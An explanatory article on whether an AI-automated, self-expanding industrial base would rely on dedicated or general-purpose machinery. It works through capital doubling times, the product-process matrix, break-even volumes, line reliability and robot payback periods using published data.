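# Specialized and general-purpose machinery in a self-expanding industrial base

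## What a self-expanding industrial base is, and the dispute over its machinery

A self-expanding industrial base is a set of factories, machines and supplies that together can produce more of everything in the set. No single machine has to copy itself. Mines and steelworks supply metal, foundries cast it, machine tools cut the castings into parts, and assembly plants turn the parts into new mining trucks, furnaces and machine tools. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect self-replication to take this collective form, with many kinds of machine spread across a set of factories.

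The world's industry already comes close to fitting the definition, except that it cannot make its own workers. People drive the trucks, set up the machine tools, repair the furnaces and design the next model of each, and their number grows slowly however much the factories produce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, explains that a country has little reason to double its factories because it would have nobody to staff the new ones. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

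If artificial intelligence could do every job in the chain, using robots for the physical ones, factories would produce their own workers, and growth would depend on how fast capital could copy itself. Binder's technical series examines how a fully automated sector gets started. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, investors divert some share of the existing economy's output into fully automated factories, which reinvest everything they produce beyond their own upkeep. A larger share makes the automated sector bigger at any given date but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which is set by how fast the sector reproduces itself.

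Economists and forecasters disagree about whether this premise will come true. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should yet be very confident of it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest, would limit this growth. Present growth is slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and cannot rise much above its trend until new factories open. The dispute over machinery is about what the factories would contain under full automation.

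### The growth rule

Let K be the value of the base's capital, and let p be its capital productivity, meaning yearly output divided by the value of the capital that produces it. Output per year is then pK. If the owners reinvest all of it and nothing wears out, capital grows according to

dK/dt = pK, which gives K(t) = K(0) × e^(pt).

The growth rate is therefore p itself. The doubling time T, the time in which the base doubles its stock of productive capital, follows from e^(pT) = 2:

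T = 0.693 / p.

Capital that makes its own value each year has p = 1 and doubles in 0.69 years, a little over eight months. Doubling takes less than a year because new machines start work before the full copy is complete. If the owners held back all new capital until the end of the year, doubling would take exactly one year. If new capital started work every quarter, it would take 0.78 years, and as the intervals shrink toward zero, the doubling time approaches 0.69 years.

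Real economies reinvest only part of their output and lose some capital to wear. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate becomes sp − d. With p = 1, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.4 per year and the doubling time is 1.7 years.

The choice of machinery affects both p and d in this formula. Using a machine that does the same work for half the price raises p, and using one that becomes useless when its product changes raises d, because the owner has to replace it as if it had worn out. Much of the argument over specialized and general-purpose equipment is about which effect is larger.

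### An estimate from American factories

Davidson and Hadshar first estimate the doubling time by comparing a year's value added in US manufacturing (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) with the value of the capital that manufacturers use. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, they reason, capital could double in a year. If it adds half as much, doubling would take two years.

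Their note gives value added of $2.6 billion in 2022 and capital of $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, which republishes figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), lists value added of $2,668 billion for that year. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which also republishes BEA data, lists a capital stock of $5,464 billion. The error is the same in both numbers, so it doesn't change the ratio. Capital productivity was 0.49, and dividing capital by value added gives 2.05 years, which matches the "about two years" in the note.

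That division leaves out the compounding within the period. Under continuous reinvestment the same figures give 1.42 years.

The method of valuing the capital matters more. BEA values its stock at current cost, roughly what the assets would cost today. Company accounts generally record what firms originally paid, less accounting depreciation. On that basis, manufacturers' net property, plant and equipment was only $2.37 trillion at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *Quarterly Financial Report* series.

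| Valuation of capital | Value added ($ trillion) | Capital ($ trillion) | Capital productivity | Capital ÷ value added (years) | Doubling time, continuous reinvestment (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost, 2022 | 2.67 | 5.46 | 0.49 | 2.05 | 1.42 |
| Current cost, 2023 | 2.82 | 5.68 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.40 |
| Company accounts, end of 2025 | 2.90 | 2.37 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Current cost is the right measure for a base that has to build its capital anew. The bottom row is there mostly to warn against mixing the two measures. But the current-cost figure is probably too high for this purpose, because BEA counts software and research as fixed assets, and a second factory can reuse a design without paying for it again. Binder's calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* uses only equipment and structures.

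The estimate also has a problem on the output side, because most of what manufacturers make is not machinery. Thomas's *U.S. Production*, a page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists value added for 2025 of $498 billion in chemicals, $292 billion in food, drink and tobacco, and $141 billion in machinery. The estimate treats a dollar of beer as a dollar of machine tools, although a brewery cannot switch to making lathes. Equating the two is reasonable only for a base that has already shifted its capital towards the goods it needs for its own growth. The estimate also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on, whose capital must be reproduced as well.

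Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate, though they consider this effect small because determined builders have finished ambitious factories in less time. The cost of human labour, very roughly half the cost of producing capital, also lengthens it. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour cost, since automated factories don't have to stop at night. The gain would vary by industry, however, because chemical plants, which belong to the largest industry on Thomas's list, commonly run day and night already.

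A different adjustment brings the figure down to "roughly 1 year or less". It assumes that abundant AI direction would make physical capital more productive and cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This factor is based on the spread in performance among present workers and firms. The best workers produce perhaps twice as much as the average and the best firms about three times as much, so bringing everyone up to the top would multiply output by six. The factor used is lower because new factories are hard to build quickly. This is the weakest step in the estimate, because differences between human workers are weak evidence of how a factory without workers would perform, and a leading firm may owe part of its lead to newer equipment or a better product, which better management would not give to other firms. Without the factor, the estimate stays near two years.

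The note's authors describe it as rough work and express limited confidence in its methods. A second method, which estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back the cost of building it, also yields about a year, but they give it less weight. In the forum summary, *The industrial explosion*, physical infrastructure copies itself "about once per year", while the note's appendix ends with initial doubling times "on the order of a few years". A doubling time of one to two years is a fair reading of the capital figures for a base that uses roughly today's machinery.

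### From special-purpose to general-purpose machinery

Special-purpose machinery is built for one product or one operation, and a production line of such machines is called a dedicated line. General-purpose machinery can do many operations on many products. Examples are the lathe, which turns a workpiece against a cutting edge; the machining centre, which is computer-controlled and mills, drills and changes its own cutters; and the robot arm.

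Specialized and general-purpose machinery are the ends of a range, and most factories mix them, often within one machine. A stamping press is general-purpose because it can form any sheet-metal part that fits on its bed and doesn't need more force than it can deliver. The die inside it, a matched set of shaped steel blocks, makes only one part. When a car maker changes the shape of a door, it scraps the die and keeps the press. Similarly, a general-purpose injection-moulding machine uses a mould made for one part, and a robot arm can be fitted with a gripper shaped for one component. Engineers call these dies, moulds and grippers tooling. A plant full of general-purpose machines can therefore still have a good deal of its money invested in specialized tooling.

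A dedicated production line contains standard motors, valves and controllers that its owner can remove and use elsewhere. A robot arm that has repeated one weld for five years has done the work of a special-purpose machine, although its owner paid for a general-purpose one. For growth, the useful measure is how much of the equipment's value survives a change of product, and how much time and work it takes to put the reusable equipment back into production.

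The humanoid robot is near the general-purpose end of the range. It appeals because it can, in principle, use tools, vehicles and workstations designed for people, so a factory could automate its remaining jobs without being rebuilt first.

### Drexler, Davidson and Hadshar, and Binder

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues for specialized machinery in *Toward deep automation*. He notes that in mass production, simple devices rarely called robots already perform most of the motions quickly. A product that needs a thousand motions can pass through a chain of a thousand devices that each make one motion. In his illustrative figures, such a chain has a thousandfold advantage in output per unit of cost. He regards humanoid robots as costly, clumsy and slow, a retrofit for the remaining jobs in factories designed for human workers.

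His scheme also uses general-purpose machines, but to build the specialized machines and not the product itself. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers make the specialized machines' unique parts, and adaptable robots could assemble them. He thinks this assembly is hard to automate, but he also thinks it matters little because it happens once per production line, not once per product. In his view the bottleneck is the engineering effort of designing all the single-motion devices, and he expects AI to remove it. His scheme therefore doesn't depend on human-level robots or full automation. People could keep doing the awkward assembly jobs while the labour needed to build and run factories fell steeply.

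Davidson and Hadshar think many of the machines may be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment suits human operators. Later, they expect large efficiency gains from dropping that constraint and building robots and equipment to suit each other. This is compatible with Drexler's account of the mature factory, but he gives humanoids almost none of the large role that Davidson and Hadshar give them in the early doublings.

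Binder uses humanoids in his growth calculations as a conservative case, not as a prediction of the future workforce. A sufficiently capable humanoid could by definition take over a worker's job, so its price gives a safe upper estimate of what automation costs. Even on that basis, he finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* calls humanoids "probably not the most efficient way to automate physical work" and gives the example of delivery, where a self-driving van is better than a robot driving an ordinary one. His 2026 essay pictures robotic arms, self-driving excavators and manipulators on mobile bases, with tools bolted directly to the arm. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3* he also removes capital that is needed only for human workers, such as offices and drivers' cabs. He still leans towards general-purpose machines,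 because he thinks they become worth building once AI can control them cheaply. Previously, every motion of an industrial arm needed expensive programming in advance.

None of these writers expects factories full of humanoids to be the lasting form of automated industry. They disagree about how much general-purpose machinery a fast-growing base would need, and for how long. Drexler's argument is strongest for factories that repeat the same motions millions of times, but a self-expanding base would have to make furnaces, presses and machine tools, which industry now builds in much smaller numbers. Drexler partly answers this by arguing that when production has to grow enormously, mass-producing the production machinery becomes practical too.

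Changing designs are the harder problem for him, and fast growth makes it worse. Based on other industries' records, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve with every one to five doublings of their number. If doublings take a year, costs halve every one to five years, and savings of that size usually come with new designs and methods. The design that a dedicated line was built to make might then be replaced soon after the line reached full speed.

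Fast growth also makes the loss easier to bear. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder discusses why a fast-growing economy does best with cheap, disposable infrastructure. After five doublings, the base is 32 times its original size, and a first-year machine's share of it has fallen to a thirty-second of what it was, even if the machine still runs perfectly. Durability is therefore worth little. A dedicated line that lasts two years can be a good purchase if it produces several times its own value in that time, and the owner of a more durable general machine with half the output may never catch up.

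## How volume and variety decide the choice of process

Manufacturers already have to choose between dedicated and general-purpose equipment. The standard advice is to base this choice on how many different products a plant makes and how many units of each. The best-known version of this advice is the product-process matrix, which Robert Hayes and Steven Wheelwright introduced in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1979.

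### The product-process matrix

The matrix is a grid. From left to right, its columns run from one-off products in small numbers to a standard commodity in large numbers. From top to bottom, its rows run from the most flexible kind of process to the most rigid:

- A job shop groups its machines by function, with the lathes in one area and the grinders in another, and each order takes its own route between them.
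- A batch process makes a run of one part on shared equipment, then resets the equipment for the next part.
- An assembly line has its stations in the order in which the product needs them, so every unit follows the same path.
- A continuous-flow plant passes material through fixed equipment without stopping.

Lecture slides from MIT Sloan give a commercial printer, a heavy equipment maker, a car plant and a sugar refinery as examples. All four lie on the grid's diagonal from top left to bottom right, where Hayes and Wheelwright expected to find most companies.

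A company that makes a standard product in a job shop is above the diagonal. Each unit takes more time than it would on a line, so the variable cost is high and the shop makes less than it could sell. A company that makes many different products on a rigid line is below the diagonal. It has bought expensive equipment but loses production time to set-ups. As Thayer (2004) summarizes the first article, a company becomes less like its competitors as it moves away from the diagonal. This can be an advantage if the company has found a niche, but otherwise it leaves it open to attack.

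Products also move through the grid as they age. St. John, Pouder and Cannon (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Product–Process Life Cycles*, describe the usual path. Early on, nobody knows which design customers want, so firms keep production flexible and change the product often. Once one design becomes dominant, volume rises and firms turn to refining the process, which makes it cheaper to run but harder to change.

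Some industries never complete this transition. St. John and colleagues give printing services and restaurants as examples. They also note that a new technology can disrupt an industry that had standardized, as small steel mills did to large integrated ones. A self-expanding industrial base would have rising volumes, which push production towards dedicated lines, but it might lack the settled designs that normally come with them.

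### The break-even volume

The matrix has no numbers on its axes, but a simple cost comparison can supply them. Suppose a dedicated line has a fixed cost F₁ and then costs c₁ for each unit, while a flexible cell (a small group of general-purpose machines) has a fixed cost F₂ and costs c₂ for each unit. The line costs more to set up and less to run. If the plant makes N units before the design changes, the two cost the same when

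F₁ + c₁N = F₂ + c₂N.

Solving for N gives the break-even volume:

N* = (F₁ − F₂) / (c₂ − c₁).

The numerator is the line's extra upfront cost, and the denominator is its saving per unit. The line is cheaper than the flexible cell only above N*.

If a line costs $20 million plus $10 a unit and a cell costs $2 million plus $40 a unit, the line requires an extra $18 million but saves $30 a unit. It therefore breaks even with the cell at 600,000 units.

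| Units made before the design changes | Dedicated line, total cost per unit | Flexible cell, total cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $110 | $50 |
| 600,000 | $43 | $43 |
| 2,000,000 | $20 | $41 |

The choice depends on the number of units made over the whole design life, not the number per year. At 200,000 units a year, the design has to last three years before the line pays for itself. The trade journal Assembly Magazine cites a finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that the life of a car model, up to its replacement or a major facelift, fell from 7.5 years in 1970 to 3.1 years in 2005. At 200,000 a year, total output per model would fall from 1.5 million units to 620,000, barely past break-even in this example. Many parts of a real car survive a facelift, so their lives are longer. The magazine suspected that the use of flexible assembly had fallen over the preceding decade,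 even though shorter model lives should have increased it, so other costs in the comparison had probably changed too.

Variety matters because it divides the volume among designs. A plant that makes 600,000 gearboxes a year in a single design recovers the cost of its line within a year. If it makes the same number in twelve designs, 50,000 of each, every design needs its own line and has to stay in production for twelve years to recover the line's cost.

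The formula treats the line as worthless after a design change, but owners can usually salvage something, which lowers the break-even volume. It also assumes that one cell can handle any volume. If a cell could make only 100,000 units a year, a plant making 200,000 would need two, and the break-even volume would fall to about 533,000.

### How well the matrix fits real factories

Hayes and Wheelwright describe process and product as going together in industry, and they also advise that companies do better near the diagonal. Researchers have tested both claims, and the description has held up better.

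Safizadeh, Ritzman and colleagues (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Product-Process Matrix*, collected data from managers at 144 US manufacturing plants. They found that the type of process correlated strongly with the degree of customization. Job shops and batch shops tended to customize more and had higher costs and higher quality.

A larger French sample shows a looser fit between product and process. In *The Product/Process Matrix*, De Meyer and Vereecke (1996) scored 1,703 small and medium-sized industrial companies, using interviews that the Banque de France had conducted with their heads in 1993. They rated product standardization from 1 to 5 and process from 1 (continuous flow) to 5 (single units). More standardized products went with larger batches, as the matrix predicts, but standardization explained only 23% of the variation in process between companies, compared with 44%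 between industry averages. An industry's products are therefore a fair guide to its typical process, but individual companies within it vary widely.

The fit was also weak among companies that make production equipment, which a self-expanding base would need most. Standardization explained 25% of the variation among 57 makers of machine tools, gears and welding equipment, and 17% among 68 makers of construction, mining, lifting and steelworks machinery.

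These low figures are only weak evidence against the break-even argument, because De Meyer and Vereecke had no reliable data on volume. They could test only whether variety predicts the process, and a company with a varied catalogue may still sell one of its products in very large numbers. Their scores also come from managers' reports on their own companies.

The fit may also have weakened over time. McDermott, Greis and Fischer (1997), in *The diminishing utility of the product/process matrix*, studied the US power-tool industry from 1970 to 1990 using a survey, interviews with executives and plant tours. The matrix described many of the firms' decisions up to 1980, but new technology and management methods then made many of its trade-offs less central. Although the study covers one industry, the change could be general, because in the break-even formula better flexible equipment narrows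 the gap in unit cost, so a dedicated line has to make more units before it pays off.

The advice to stay near the diagonal has much weaker support. De Meyer and Vereecke compared the profits of companies close to the diagonal with those of companies far from it:

| Position | Companies | Return on sales | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above: standard products, flexible process | 62 | 11.4% | 12.3% |
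| Close to the diagonal | 1,019 | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Far below: varied products, rigid process | 115 | 12.1% | 8.4% |

The middle row doesn't have the highest returns, although it should if the advice were right. The companies far above the diagonal did at least as well as those near it, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Those far below earned less on their investment and more on their sales, but the sales result disappeared when the researchers moved the cut-off.

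Return on investment is the more relevant column for a base that is trying to grow, because it relates profit to the capital used to earn it. The low figure in the bottom row suggests that making varied products on high-volume equipment ties up a lot of capital. De Meyer and Vereecke suspected that the companies in that row had invested heavily in flexible manufacturing systems, computer-controlled groups of machines whose makers promised variety at mass-production cost.

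Safizadeh and colleagues similarly found that some continuous-flow plants managed to customize by using flexible automation and sharing parts across products, but those that customized without such measures performed weakly. However, *An Empirical Study of Flexibility in Manufacturing*, published in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, found that some kinds of flexibility did not raise costs or reduce quality.

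Helkiö and Tenhiälä (2013), in *A contingency theoretical perspective to the product‐process matrix*, concluded that most earlier studies had either found no support for the performance claim or contradicted it. They proposed a broader version and tested it with survey data from 151 plants. Their version rates a process by how specific it is to its task, which depends on technology as well as layout. It also replaces product variety with the complexity of the whole production task and accounts for how fast the plant's surroundings change. Including technology is important for automated factories because a robot cell and a row of single-purpose machines can have the same layout.

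A survey at a single date may also misjudge companies that plan ahead. Li and Fine (1988) modeled Hayes and Wheelwright's reasoning mathematically and found that the best policy can leave some of a plant's flexibility unused at certain stages of a product's life. Such a plant would look mismatched in a survey even though its owner had chosen well. Companies with severe mismatches may also have closed before anyone could interview them, which would make the diagonal look less important than it is.

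### What changes when volume keeps doubling

In a base that doubles every year, production of a given gearbox grows from 10,000 to 640,000 a year in six years. With the costs in the example, a dedicated line would then pay for itself within a year. The break-even volume varies by product and can be low for expensive machines. A dedicated furnace plant that cost an extra $18 million and saved $100,000 on each furnace would break even at 180 furnaces. Each doubling brings more products past break-even, which supports Drexler's expectation that industry could come to mass-produce its production machinery.

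Frequent redesign delays this process but doesn't necessarily stop it. If engineers replace the gearbox every year and output doubles every year, each version still has twice the production run of the one before. Volume per design stops growing only if design lives shorten as fast as output rises, or if the base uses its extra output to make more kinds of gearbox. A growing base can increase both variety and volume, even though the matrix puts them at opposite ends of one axis.

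Fast growth also raises the cost of paying for a line in advance. The extra $18 million could have gone into other capital that doubles every year, so a dollar saved three years from now is worth only 12.5 cents today. At a steady 200,000 units a year, the line saves $6 million a year. Three years of those savings are worth $7.6 million at the date of purchase, far less than $18 million. The plant would have to make about 475,000 units a year for the line to break even.

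If demand for the part doubles every year along with the base, the savings grow as fast as their value shrinks, and a line that starts at 200,000 units a year again breaks even after three years. But the line needs enough spare capacity to raise its output eightfold in that time. A line that is full from its first day doesn't benefit from growth, so its owner has to justify it by the steady-volume calculation. Growth therefore favours dedicated lines most strongly for parts that don't yet fill one. Once a part fills a line, the choice depends on how much the line can make before the design changes.

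Cheap robot labour, by contrast, favours the flexible cell. Suppose $25 of the cell's $40 unit cost pays for people to load, adjust and inspect, and robots can do the same work for $5. The cell's unit cost falls to $20. The dedicated line uses little labour, so its unit cost stays near $10. The saving from using the line shrinks from $30 a unit to $10, and the break-even volume triples to 1.8 million units, or nine years of output at 200,000 a year.

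That calculation holds the price of the line constant, which is probably wrong if AI also does the engineering. Much of the cost of a dedicated line comes from designing, building and debugging equipment that nobody has built before. If automation cut the line's price from $20 million to $8 million, the break-even volume would return to 600,000. If AI could design machinery before it could handle parts, dedicated lines would get cheaper first, and the break-even volume would fall. Cheap, capable robots would later raise it again.

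Robots also can't remove the whole gap in unit cost, because some of it is machine time. A part that needs ten minutes of cutting occupies a machining centre for ten minutes whether a person or a robot loads it. A dedicated line can divide the same cutting among many stations that work at once, and whether this saves capital depends on the stations' total cost.

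## Output per unit of capital: robots compared with dedicated machines

Drexler's claim that dedicated machinery has a thousandfold advantage over robots rests on three premises in *Toward deep automation*: a product takes 1,000 motions to make, a device that performs only one of those motions costs a hundredth as much as a robot, and the device works ten times as fast.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a robot costs C and takes one second per motion. A product requires 1,000 motions, so 1,000 robots working side by side finish one product a second and cost 1,000C. Each device in the chain takes a tenth of a second per motion and costs C/100, so the chain of 1,000 devices finishes ten products a second and costs 10C. The chain therefore produces ten times as much with a hundredth of the capital.

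The number of motions cancels out of this calculation. A chain of 50 devices would have the same thousandfold advantage over 50 robots, because the advantage comes entirely from each device being cheaper and faster than a robot. Dividing up the work helps only by making such simple devices possible.

The advantage also depends on selling everything the chain can make, which at ten products a second is about 315 million a year. The table shows the effect of lower demand if a robot costs $100,000, which puts the chain's hardware at $1 million. The last column adds $10 million for design, assuming each device needs 100 hours of engineering at $100 an hour.

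| Products needed per year | Robots needed | Cost of robots | Chain's advantage, hardware only | Chain's advantage, with design cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 million | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1,000 | 91 |
| 31.5 million | 1,000 | $100 million | 100 | 9 |
| 3.15 million | 100 | $10 million | 10 | 0.9 |
| 315,000 | 10 | $1 million | 1 | 0.09 |

If only 315,000 items are needed a year, ten robots costing the same as the chain's hardware can make them, while the chain would be idle 99.9% of the time. A growing industrial base might well need 315 million identical bearings or screws a year, but not that many furnaces.

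An engineer facing low demand would build a shorter chain, with each device making several motions at a slower pace, because it would cost less and sit idle less. A second copy of a chain also needs no new design work, so the last column makes chains look worse than they would be in a base that builds many copies.

### Stoppages in a long chain

An unbuffered chain of 1,000 devices stops whenever one of them breaks down, whereas a breakdown in one of 1,000 robots leaves the other 999 working. If each device works 99.9% of the time and devices fail independently, all 1,000 are working at once only 0.999^1000 of the time, or about 37%.

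That figure assumes that stations can fail even while they stand idle. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides, uses the more common assumption that a machine fails only while it is working. Let p be the chance that a station fails during one cycle, and r the chance that a broken station is back in service after one more cycle. While the line completes U cycles, a station fails about pU times, and each repair costs 1/r cycles on average. Adding up the lost time for every station gives a formula named after the engineer John Buzacott:

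share of time the line runs = 1 / (1 + sum of p/r over all stations).

A station that works 99.9% of the time on its own has a p/r of about 0.001. In a line of a thousand such stations, these ratios add up to about 1, and the line runs about half the time.

| Each station's own working time | Line of 1,000, stations can fail while idle | Line of 1,000, stations fail only while working |
|---|---|---|
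| 99% | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 91% |

If Drexler's chain lost half its output, it would still have a 500-fold advantage at full demand. Faulty parts could reduce output much more, because clearing a jam takes just as long on a faster machine.

Boothroyd Dewhurst's *Automatic Assembly*, a tutorial for the firm's cost-estimating software, analyzes a machine that puts together a small assembly of eight parts every two seconds. The software assumes by default that two parts in a thousand are faulty and that each one stops the machine for 30 seconds. Seven of the eight parts go in automatically, so jams add an average of 0.42 seconds per assembly, or just over 17% of the machine's time. If the same machine ran ten times as fast, it would need 0.2 seconds of work for each assembly but still lose 0.42 seconds to jams, so its output would rise by a factor of only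 3.9.

If 100 of the 1,000 motions in Drexler's chain insert a part, then with the same defaults the chain would stop for an average of six seconds per product and work for a tenth of a second. It would run 1.6% of the time, and its thousandfold advantage would shrink to about 16. Limiting stoppages to a tenth of the time would require parts with only about four faults per million. Those defaults are one firm's assumptions, and an automated factory could inspect parts before feeding them or clear jams faster than a technician can. Still, in this example, parts would need far fewer faults before the extra speed was worth paying for.

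Buffers, which are stores of partly finished products between stations, recover much of the loss. During a jam, stations downstream can work from the buffers before them, and stations upstream can keep filling the buffers after them. Gershwin explains that with unlimited buffers, a line produces as fast as its slowest machine would alone. In the example with 100 inserted parts, each inserting station loses 0.06 seconds to jams per 0.1 seconds of work, so the chain would run about 62% of the time instead of 1.6%.

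Real buffers are finite. They take up floor space, require handling equipment and tie up money in the products waiting in them. Bridging a 30-second stop at ten products a second takes 300 products, which fit in a tray if they are connectors but need warehouse space if they are gearboxes. For the same total lost time, frequent short stops do less harm than rare long ones, because a small buffer can cover a short stop.

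General-purpose machines can also serve as backups for dedicated ones. *Productivity of Synchronized Serial Production Lines with Flexible Reserve Capacity* (2023) considers a line without buffers in which standby machines, each able to perform any operation on the line, take over from dedicated stations that fail. A few expensive machines would then cover for many more cheap ones, and their flexibility would be useful even if the product never changed.

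### Moving the product and balancing the line

Each station in Drexler's chain has a tenth of a second to move the product into place and work on it. If the stations are 10 centimetres apart and the product stops at each one, with half the time spent on travel, it has to speed up and brake at about 16 times the acceleration of gravity, ten times a second. A small clamped part can survive that, but a gearbox needs a slower line or one on which the tools travel alongside a continuously moving product, which makes the tools more complicated. The assumed tenfold speed is therefore most plausible for small, light products.

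The work must also divide evenly among the stations, since the slowest one sets the pace. Manufacturers usually solve this by installing copies of the slow station. In the Boothroyd Dewhurst example, fitting a metal plate takes a person 8.56 seconds, so keeping up with the machine's two-second cycle takes five people working in parallel. If 20 of Drexler's 1,000 motions took a full second each, the chain would need ten of each of those stations, or 180 extra devices. That adds 18% to the hardware cost if the extra devices cost the same as the others, which is small compared with the effect of low demand or jams.

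### Prices and speeds of real machines

The premise that a dedicated device costs a hundredth as much as a robot is harder to support. In the Boothroyd Dewhurst example, the station that inserts two nuts every two seconds needs a $5,000 feeder to line up the nuts and a $20,000 workhead to place them. The whole nine-station machine costs about $219,000, even though five of its stations are staffed by people. According to an article in Assembly Magazine, feeding a single part costs tens of thousands of dollars.

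A feeder and workhead make several motions, so it is fairest to compare the complete job. An engineer quoted in Assembly Magazine's *Assembly Automation* estimates that a person takes five to six seconds to load any part by hand. At that pace, a humanoid would need at least ten seconds to load the two nuts, five times as long as the station. If the humanoid costs $100,000, the $25,000 station produces about 20 times as much per dollar, excluding the cost of its share of the conveyor and controls. If the humanoid costs $30,000, the station produces about six times as much per dollar.

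Cheaper design and mass-produced components could raise the factor towards Drexler's, but robots are getting cheaper too. Binder reports that the Chinese robot maker Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

Placement machines, used in electronics factories, fall between robots and dedicated machines. They only pick up tiny components and set them on circuit boards, but they can handle many different boards with a new program and a new set of component feeders. Yamaha Motor's *Surface Mounter* page lists models that place between 46,000 and 120,000 components an hour. The fastest of these places 33 a second, far more than a person could place by hand.

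Such ratings are best-case figures. Yamaha Motor rated its YSM40R, since discontinued, at 200,000 components an hour under optimum conditions but 140,000 under IPC9850, an industry test standard.

The equipment seller Manncorp publishes prices for complete lines, in Manncorp's *SMT Assembly Lines*, Manncorp's *High Mix OEM PCB Assembly Line* and Manncorp's *Low Volume OEM PCB Assembly Line*:

| Line | List price | Components per hour | Components per hour per $1,000 |
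|---|---|---|---|
| Low volume | $67,985 | 3,000 | 44 |
| High mix | $164,995 | 8,000 | 48 |
| High volume | $607,995, plus feeders | 44,000 | 72 |

The high-volume line is almost 15 times as fast as the low-volume one, but its output per dollar is only about 1.6 times as high. The packages don't match exactly, since the cheapest has a hand-operated solder paste printer and the most expensive includes an inspection machine. The prices seem to be in a realistic range, since NPL paid £77,000 for a single placement system, according to the British government site Contracts Finder (2021).

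A humanoid loading one part every five seconds would handle 720 an hour. That is 24 an hour per $1,000 if it costs $30,000, and seven if it costs $100,000. The high-volume line's hourly output per dollar is therefore between three and ten times the humanoid's, even though the line's price also covers its other equipment. The comparison still overstates the humanoid's performance, because a humanoid would struggle to place components a fraction of a millimetre wide. The placement machine gets most of its speed from specializing in one operation, but it can still be used for different products.

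### Boothroyd's comparison

Boothroyd's *Design for Assembly* (1987) compared the cost of assembling one small sheet-metal product by hand, by robot and by high-speed special-purpose machine. The original design had 24 parts, 20 of them fasteners such as screws, nuts and washers.

| Method | Assumed output per year | Assembly cost per product |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Any | 98 cents |
| Robots | 200,000 | about 38 cents |
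| Special-purpose machines | 2.4 million | about 14 cents |

The robots' estimated cost per product was almost three times that of the special-purpose machines, but the special-purpose machines were producing 12 times as much. Boothroyd chose a favourable volume for each method. The estimates are of cost per product and include labour, so they don't directly measure output per unit of capital, and they describe the robots of the 1980s. Still, the difference is far smaller than a factor of 1,000.

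Redesigning the product saved more than either kind of machine. Boothroyd asks whether each part must move relative to the others, be made of a different material, or be separate so that the others can be assembled. Most of the 24 parts met none of these criteria, and the ideal redesign had two parts that snap together. Hand assembly then cost about eight cents, 92% less than before, and automation could save only about four cents more. He concludes that automation becomes harder to justify as a design improves.

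This bears on Drexler's first premise. AI that could design 1,000 single-motion devices could presumably also redesign the product to need fewer motions, which would help robots as well as chains of devices. But redesign can also favour dedicated machinery. In the Boothroyd Dewhurst tutorial, the metal plate needs five people because a feeder can't detect its orientation. Once the designer crops the plate's edges to show where the holes are, one automatic station replaces the five people, and the machine's assembly cost falls by more than 90%. A robot with good vision could have handled the original plate, so part of a robot's value is that it can handle products nobody has redesigned.

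### Machines that copy themselves

These comparisons all concern making a product. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) instead compares how fast specialized and general-purpose systems could reproduce themselves. It models two hypothetical molecular-scale factories that start with the same mass. One consists of "mills", which carry parts past fixed tools on conveyors, and the other consists of programmable arms. In the model, the mills copy themselves in one second and the arms in 40 seconds.

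According to the paper, this result is highly sensitive to the assumed conveyor speed, part size and time per arm motion. With Drexler's own figures from *Nanosystems*, his book on molecular manufacturing, the times are about three seconds for the mills and five for the arms, so the two types are nearly equal. Nobody has built either system, so the model is useful mainly as evidence that a large advantage for specialization doesn't follow from the principle alone.

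Freitas and Merkle also point out that general-purpose machines have an advantage during growth, because a new arm can start on whatever job is next, while a new mill sits idle until its companion mills are finished and connected. A chain of 1,000 devices produces nothing until the last one is installed. If builders install the devices at a steady rate over a year, the average device sits idle for six months. Capital that doubles every year would grow by 41% elsewhere in that time.

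### How soon a humanoid pays for itself

Arguments for humanoid robots usually start with how quickly one would pay for itself. Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces work paid at $30 an hour. Running around the clock, it would do about $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar compare a robot with a worker who earns $40,000 a year. They assume the robot would work three times as many hours and, under AI direction, do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The two estimates of the robot's yearly earnings are close, so nearly all the difference in payback time comes from the price.

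Davidson and Hadshar then give two reasons why robots could not double in number that fast. First, a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, the owner would have to recover the whole cost of a new factory from the first year's robots, and the charge would be ten times as high. Second, rushed construction costs more. A factory takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish in weeks.

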